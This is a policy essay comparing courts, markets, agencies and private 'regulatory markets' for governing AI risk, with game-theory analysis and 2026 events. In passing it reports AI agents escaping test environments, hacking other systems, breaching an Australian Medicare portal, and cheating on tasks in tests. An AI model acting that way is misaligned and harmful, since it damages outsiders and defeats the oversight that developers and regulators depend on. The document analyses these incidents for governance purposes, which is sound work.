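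In a severe AI disaster, causation may be the hardest thing to prove. Ball and Rozenshtein point out that an attack might leave no detailed record of what the attacker asked a model. Victims would then struggle to show that the model made any difference. Holding developers liable without fault would not solve this, because victims would still have to prove causation. Frazier adds that victims may be unable to show that the harm was foreseeable, or what standard of care the developer should have met.

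The damages may also exceed what the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If the developer with the $50 million precaution has $20 billion in assets, a $100 billion disaster can cost it at most $20 billion. Lowering the chance of disaster by one in a thousand then saves it $20 million a year on average, or $10 million if victims would win only half the time. Even with another $10 million from customers, the precaution costs more than it brings in. A company with $100 billion in assets that was sure to lose in court would take the precaution. Liability therefore works best on the richest developers, and less well the larger the possible disaster. Dickinson suggests private insurance for people who have no legal claim. That would compensate victims, but if the developer never pays, the insurance gives it no added reason to be careful.

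Relying on courts can also mean delay. Dickinson wants legal restrictions to come only after harm has occurred. A company that expects to be sued still has a reason to take care beforehand, but courts develop standards by deciding cases, and they have had no cases about a kind of disaster that has never happened. They can be slow even when they have plenty of cases. Dickinson blames Congress for the vague Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but by his own account the federal appeals courts disagreed about its meaning for decades before the Supreme Court settled the matter by six votes to three.

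Dickinson examines agencies more closely than courts. His article has sections on lawmakers' ignorance, regulatory capture, biased enforcement, self-interested officials and rules that go out of date, but none on the corresponding weaknesses of courts. He prefers judges because they see the facts of an actual dispute and hear from both sides. But a judge deciding whether a model's design was reasonable also lacks much of the knowledge that Dickinson says regulators lack. Frazier, who once clerked at the Montana Supreme Court, says that state judges often have little training in technical subjects and that later courts may feel bound by early mistakes. He says this to criticise RAISE, but it applies equally to ordinary lawsuits over AI.

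Opponents of regulation also disagree about how much courts should do. Ball and Rozenshtein would stop states from creating liability rules for AI beyond a presumption that users are responsible for how they use it. Anyone who accepts that proposal cannot also rely on the stricter liability that Dickinson says courts could adopt. Opponents therefore need to specify which law would apply without an AI statute.

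Cole describes an earlier dispute of this kind. Richard Epstein, the legal scholar whom Dickinson relies on most for his view of the common law, wanted courts to hear many more claims from landowners whose property loses value because of regulation. Neil Komesar, another legal scholar, objected that Epstein had not accounted for the drawbacks of giving courts this larger role. Komesar argued that it would require a judiciary so large that its basic character would change, and that most landowners might be better off with the legislature's mistakes.

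Cole finds the same omission in Demsetz's 1967 paper on property rights, and so accuses Demsetz of taking the nirvana approach himself. Demsetz wanted to explain why societies tend to replace common property with private property. He examined at length the cost of getting people who share land to agree on rules for using it, and assumed that any change would need everyone's consent. But he did not try to estimate the cost of dividing the land into private plots. Cole grants that Demsetz may have been right about the advantages of private ownership, but says the analysis was not enough to show it.

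## How to compare the arrangements that are actually available

Demsetz counted the cost of running an arrangement when he judged its efficiency. Critics object that this method makes any arrangement that survives look efficient. If nobody has changed a wasteful arrangement, then changing it must cost more than it would gain, and once we count that cost, the arrangement looks efficient after all. By this reasoning, an unregulated AI industry would count as efficient this year, and so would a licensing agency next year if Congress created one.

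Fabella and Fabella (2016), in *Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state*, report that Zerbe and McCurdy wanted to abandon the concept of market failure, because a failure that persists must be too expensive for the people involved to fix. But a government might be able to fix it for less. Suppose a company's practice costs its 100 million customers a total of $100 million a year more than the company gains from it. If it would cost the customers $150 million a year to organise and bargain with the company, the practice will persist. If a government could ban it for $40 million a year, society would be $60 million a year better off.

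The economist Oliver Williamson's remediableness criterion allows for this. Under it, we presume that an existing practice is efficient unless someone can describe a "superior feasible alternative" and put it in place with an expected net gain, after counting the costs of the change. A practice's survival doesn't prove that it is efficient, but critics have to produce the better alternative. Fabella and Fabella add that the answer depends on the government in question, since a competent one may be able to fix a problem that a corrupt one would make worse. The idea is older than Demsetz. In 1912 Arthur Pigou, the economist best known for proposing taxes to correct markets, warned against comparing real markets with the best adjustments "that economists in their studies can imagine".

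Whether an arrangement is feasible depends on who is choosing. If a bill's opponents have the votes to block it, a campaigner should look for another bill. But a legislator can't justify voting against it by calling it infeasible if the only obstacle is that legislators like her will vote against it.

Williamson's criterion is also hard to apply to new institutions and rare disasters, because neither has a track record. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and we want to know whether a new rule halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% if the rule did nothing and 95% if it worked. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would, after ten such years, be only about 51% confident that the rule worked. With so little evidence, the verdict depends almost entirely on the presumption in favour of existing practice,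 which supports the AI Act in Brussels and the absence of a federal statute in Washington.

### Following one problem through each institution

Neil Komesar, the legal scholar who criticised Epstein's plans for the courts, treats markets, courts and the political process as alternative ways of making the same decision. He recommends tracing one problem through all three. Cole explains that otherwise a market failure leads to a government programme, the programme fails, and people call for a return to the market. The remedy may even fail for the same reason as the arrangement it replaced.

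In 2026, several companies were testing agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, when the agents broke into other organisations' systems. Suppose better containment would cost developers $40 million a year and prevent $150 million a year of harm to outsiders (all figures in this example are invented).

The market gives developers some reason to take the precaution, because break-ins embarrass them. Suppose avoiding that embarrassment is worth $15 million to them. The courts give them another reason, but only if victims notice a break-in and trace it to the developer. If victims trace a fifth of break-ins and win damages for half of those, the precaution saves developers a tenth of $150 million, or $15 million. The total benefit to developers is $30 million, so those who care only about profit will not spend the $40 million it costs.

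The political process could produce a rule requiring developers to tell victims about break-ins, at a cost of $20 million a year. If victims then learned of more than a third of break-ins, expected damages would exceed $25 million, and taking the precaution would save developers money. The rule would fail if developers hid their break-ins. Alternatively, an agency could license developers and prescribe how they contain their agents, at a cost of $50 million in staff and delayed research. But the agency might prescribe outdated methods that cost just as much and prevent only $50 million of harm.

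| Arrangement | Yearly net gain if it works | How it could fail | Yearly result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and courts alone | $110 million | Victims do not find out who harmed them | No change |
| Duty to tell victims | $90 million | Developers hide break-ins | $20 million loss |
| Licensing | $60 million | The agency prescribes outdated methods | $40 million loss |

The table leaves out damages because they only move money from developers to victims. If customers and courts are failing, the duty to tell victims is worth trying if it has more than an 18% chance of working, and licensing if it has more than a 40% chance. The most useful thing to find out is how often victims learn who harmed them. The best option may be a rule that mainly helps lawsuits work, which a debate between "regulation" and "the market" would leave out.

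### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose another mixture. They argue that governments can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and that the industry bodies that write technical standards don't answer to voters. A government would instead set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would set requirements, monitor the company and penalise violations. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would cover.

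Companies could switch to a cheaper regulator but, in theory, not to a laxer one, because the government would audit results and could revoke the licence of a regulator that missed its targets. Regulators would therefore compete to meet the same standard at lower cost, and investors would have a reason to pay for better testing tools.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would decide whether each company's testing "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not get dangerous help from the model.

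This example is harder than the one about cars. A government can count accidents, but it can't compare red-teaming companies by how many biological attacks their clients' models have enabled, because that number will hopefully be zero for all of them. The expert group would have to judge the testing methods instead, which is the technical work that governments supposedly do badly. Hadfield and Clark expect the government's job to be somewhat easier because it might oversee five or ten regulators rather than 1,000 companies. But far fewer than 1,000 companies develop the most advanced models, and they admit that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

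Hadfield and Clark mostly avoid idealizing private regulators that compete for clients. They warn that these regulators might help their clients cheat, and that the scheme works only if governments pay for proper oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as cases where such oversight was missing. But they write that inventing regulatory technology is "just not what the public sector is good at" without examining public bodies as carefully as private ones.

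Some states are trying parts of the idea. Illinois has its law on auditors, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that California will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. But the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

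### The "Both eyes open" model

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, regulators that invest catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the others never do. Companies see which kind of regulator they face, then decide whether to develop AI safely. Over time, companies and regulators copy peers that are doing better.

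The companies race in pairs for a prize. In the example, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but gives it a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Ignoring some small terms, two companies that take precautions get 50 each. If only one skips them, it gets 60 on average and its rival gets nothing. If both skip them, they average 30 each. Each company therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both took them.

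More generally, let *p* be the chance of avoiding disaster and *s* the speed advantage. Two unsafe companies get 50*ps* each, which is less than 50 when *ps* is below 1. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 25 from being safe and 75*ps* from being unsafe, so it will be safe only if *ps* is below 1/3. Bova and colleagues call the region in between the "dilemma zone". In the example *ps* is 0.6. (Their text prints both inequalities the wrong way round, but the example fits only this way.)

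A strong regulator can solve the problem, because it slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one, and cutting corners no longer pays. But being strong costs a regulator 1 unit more than being weak, so the government has to make up the difference. Bova and colleagues compare two ways of doing so, each with a payment of 1.2:

- **Bounty incentives** pay regulators for catching unsafe companies. When companies see a strong regulator they behave, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a weak regulator loses nothing. Regulators stop investing and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help.
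- **Vigilant incentives** pay every regulator, then take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. If companies behave only under strong regulators, a strong regulator ends up with 0.2 and a weak one with nothing, so it pays to be strong.

Vigilant incentives work imperfectly even in the model. Once companies are reliably safe, some regulators stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return.

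Bova and colleagues then compare this scheme with direct government regulation, assuming that the government detects unsafe companies as often as a strong private regulator does. The government reduces risk more and eliminates the dilemma zone. But it also slows companies down in cases where, in the model, speed is worth the risk, whereas private regulators tend to stop investing there because they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues conclude that regulatory markets strike a much better balance under uncertainty, though they see these markets as a complement to government regulation.

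The result depends heavily on what the model counts as good for society, which in the basic version is the total payoff of the AI companies, with no harm to anyone else. Bova and colleagues averaged results over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and every level of risk, all treated as equally likely. Judged by the companies' payoffs, cutting corners is better in about 60% of that range, so a government that always enforces safety is bound to look excessive. In a separate test, they added harm to outsiders and found that overregulation stops being an important concern once that harm is large enough. They also assume that the government can't relax enforcement when the risk is low, which a real agency might learn to do.

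Vigilant incentives require a very capable government too. In the model, a weak regulator always loses its payment if its companies are unsafe, which assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a fraction *m* of them, a weak regulator keeps 1.2(1 − *m*) on average, and being strong is more profitable only if *m* is above 0.83. A government that discovered half the misses would have to pay more than 2 units instead of more than 1. Bova and colleagues say the government must monitor AI companies independently, but the model does not include the cost of doing so.

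The model also leaves out regulatory capture. Bova and colleagues suggest that capturing many private regulators would be harder than capturing one agency, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The journal version of *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) reports weaker benefits with about 10 AI companies, which is closer to the situation at the frontier, than with 50. The model gives a good reason not to pay auditors by the violation, but it is weak evidence that private regulators would do better than an agency.

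### What happened in 2026

Both sides can cite events from 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

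These cases show that company safeguards failed, but not that an agency would have prevented the failures. They also don't show how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many tasks the agents attempted, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents. California's SB 53 was already in force, so the cases don't show how the market works alone. The Medicare delay is better evidence for a duty to tell victims quickly, though such a duty does little until the developer notices the breach.

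Gray Swan, a security startup, tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so much of the variation is between models from the same company under the same laws. The results show that at least one company can build a model that rarely cheats in these tests, and that a private firm can publish the comparison for customers to use. They don't show whether customers will use it, or whether a rule would bring the worst models closer to the best.

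Europe provides the main test of public rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

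MacCarthy and Beier point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) that the summer's incidents happened during development and testing, before the companies had released the models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, this could be a serious gap, and any comparison of the Act with the market has to take it into account. We can't tell from the incidents whether the Commission's fines deter anyone, because most of OpenAI's published cases happened before the Commission could impose fines.

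The United States has a mixture of regulation and markets. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the administration used export controls against Anthropic in June and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, then lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Americans who reject an AI statute may therefore get presidential regulation instead of an unregulated market.

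On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against, as happened with New York City's hiring audits. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could also ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

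Who writes the standards will also matter. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that AI providers increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. If incidents fall in 2027, the cause could be the auditors' work, but it could also be the European investigations, New York's RAISE Act, or companies getting better at containing their agents.

### Two proposals for better comparisons

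Burcu Esmer and N. Bugra Ozel argue in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed* (2026), a Knowledge at Wharton article, for a standardised, independently verified system to track the harms of AI. If every company counted incidents in the same way and reported how much its agents were used, we could compare incident rates instead of lists of incidents. Outside checks would also make it harder for a company to look safe by not looking for problems.

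A comparison can measure the wrong thing. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticises oversight based on benchmarks because they do not capture how models "perform for the test". Counting actual harms, such as break-ins, avoids some of this problem because the count does not depend on how well a model did in testing. But it cannot measure a disaster that has not happened yet, so it would have to include near misses.

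Better data would not show what would have happened without a rule, either. Researchers usually compare places with and without the rule, but large developers often follow one jurisdiction's rule everywhere, as Anthropic did with its watermark. Governments could make comparison easier by introducing rules in stages, for instance by applying a new audit requirement to randomly chosen models first.

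Ramzanali and Lenhart say the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes and industries to new technology. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They contrast this with a popular proposal for an industry-run body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) says the success of such a body will depend on its design. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that an AI version would have no comparable body of law to enforce and no agency supervising it.

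This is a fair comparison of FINRA with its proposed copy, but the new agency needs the same scrutiny. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it. That finding weakens the case for FINRA, but also the assumption that an expert agency will make up for a weak private regulator. The new agency's work on competition could also fall short. McGinnis and Stippich (2024) invoke the nirvana fallacy to criticise antitrust remedies, arguing that an imperfect market may sometimes be better than the remedy.

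An agency could still be worth creating, and good statistics on AI harms would help Congress judge whether it is. But a separate body should collect those statistics, because the agency would otherwise be measuring its own performance.
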